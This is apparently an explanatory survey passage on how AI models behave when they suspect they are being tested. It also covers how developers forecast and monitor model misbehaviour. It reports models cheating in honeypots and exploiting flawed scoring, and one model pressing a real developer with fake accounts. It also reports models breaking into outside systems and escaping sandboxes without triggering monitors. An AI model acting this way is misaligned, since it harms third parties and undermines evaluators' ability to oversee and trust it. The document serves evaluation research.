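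Comparing how a model's awareness of being tested and its misbehaviour rise and fall together during training doesn't settle the matter either, because training changes many other things about the model at the same time. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked how often its o3 model reasoned about being graded or overseen. Between a late stage of training and release, this reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent in a test of whether the model would falsify records, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, the reasoning rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

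An experiment has to change only what the model is told about being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
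|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Adding one sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths. The 34 percent rate without the sentence may underestimate cheating in real use, because the model could already have suspected a test in some of those runs. But the sentence might have worked as a hint to behave well, whatever the model inferred about its situation. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison covers one task and one sentence, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments.

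peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. The model exploited them, although it had cheated in almost none of the runs in most of peralice's honeypots. This is again a single task, but it suggests that a low rate of cheating in honeypots may not carry over to flaws that nobody planted.

Experiments on other models have found similar effects. OpenAI's post cites earlier work on o3, which found that awareness of being tested affected how often the model misbehaved. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which also makes them harder to monitor.

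Awareness of being tested does not always make a model's results look better. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people.

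A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation therefore does little to excuse bad behaviour in a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. The belief can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, and the models broke into other organisations' systems.

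XenoSpectrum reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in such tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The test scores fit both explanations, which predict different behaviour in real use.

### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to take the test prompts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers choose conversations at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message, have the unreleased model write the next answer, and use another model to grade it. Common kinds of use appear more often in the sample, so the researchers don't have to reweight the results by frequency.

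The new model also has few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts produced by another copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also counted how often the copy that produced the transcripts had reasoned about oversight.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Contained reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
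| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated from real use | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics problems) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The last row shows that a model can recognise a test when asked but hardly ever mention it unprompted. A count of unprompted mentions therefore measures something much narrower than the ability to tell tests from real use.

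In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use. Across this and earlier releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time. In the subset of categories covered by OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for predictions based on those prompts.

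The simulation was about as accurate overall as a much cruder forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The cruder forecast was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories, and the simulation's average score was no better. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favours the cruder forecast. Developers most need a forecast when rates change substantially, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where they did.

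The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own period of use. Because these inputs were right, any gap from the real rate had to come from the simulation. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers in conversations from the time of GPT-5.2 to isolate the effect of the change in inputs.

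Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, partly because it did not reproduce the model's tools faithfully. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The inputs therefore changed little between these two models, but both were chat assistants with similar abilities. Williams and colleagues warn that the result is not evidence about a model with substantially new abilities, because people might use it in ways that don't appear in earlier conversations.

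Tools are hard to simulate because their replies depend on files and websites that change. Letting an untested model act on real files and websites could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For programming agents used inside OpenAI, another model therefore simulated the tools' replies. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance, when the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only connections. Without these aids, the judge made this mistake 11.6 percent of the time.

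Even a perfect simulation cannot reveal failures that are absent from its sample. OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million will miss it about 90 percent of the time. The ChatGPT sample also left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. Because the method simulates only one answer, it may also miss problems that build up over several exchanges with the new model.

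Outsiders can't see OpenAI's conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly good for such old data. Evaluators who lack real conversations can also imitate them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that builds realistic settings for alignment tests, though how realistic they are depends on what the tool's designers know about real use.

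### Varying the context on purpose

Real conversations show how often a model misbehaves, but they are less useful for finding out why, because many of their features vary together. In a test scenario, evaluators can change each feature separately. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measures how twelve such features affect whether models take unauthorised actions in several simulated environments. Conflicts and threats in the scenario made these actions more common, as earlier studies had found.

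The study guarded against regression to the mean. Suppose an evaluator runs many scenarios ten times each and selects the one in which the model misbehaved eight times. Some of those eight were probably due to chance, so a second set of runs will tend to show less misbehaviour even if nothing has changed. An evaluator who altered the scenario in between would wrongly attribute the drop to the alteration.

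Twelve factors with two settings each give 4,096 combinations, but an evaluator can estimate each factor's average effect without running them all. If the evaluator sets every factor at random in each run, 1,000 runs will include about 500 with each setting of any given factor. Finding settings that are dangerous only in combination takes far more data. There are 66 pairs of factors, and a particular combination of all twelve settings would appear in only about a fifth of 1,000-run experiments.

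The evaluator also has to think of the factors to vary. Whether the model is being tested is especially hard to vary, because every run is a test. An evaluator can add or remove clues that a run is a test, as peralice did, but if the model still classifies most runs as likely tests, the measured effect of a threat may differ from its effect in real use.

### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can also release a model to a few users first and monitor its behaviour. This exposes the model to real inputs, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Long tasks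 on networked computers had been hard to test in that time.

The sampling bound applies to each stage of a gradual release. If a developer first gives a model 1 percent of ten million daily queries, a failure that occurs once in a million queries will appear about once every ten days. After full release, it will occur about ten times a day. Early users may also differ from later ones. If the early users are the AI company's own employees, for instance, they will probably make few attempts to misuse the model.

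Monitoring real use helps only if it detects failures. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins described above. It missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company came across these by chance while preparing files for an outside evaluator, and then found the fourth break-in. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. Repeating a search can uncover break-ins that the first one missed, but this can happen months too late to prevent them.

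Monitoring is harder when the monitor must act in time to stop an agent. AISI tested this by having models try to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

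Reading a model's reasoning as well as its actions should help, but models need to write down less and less of it. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.
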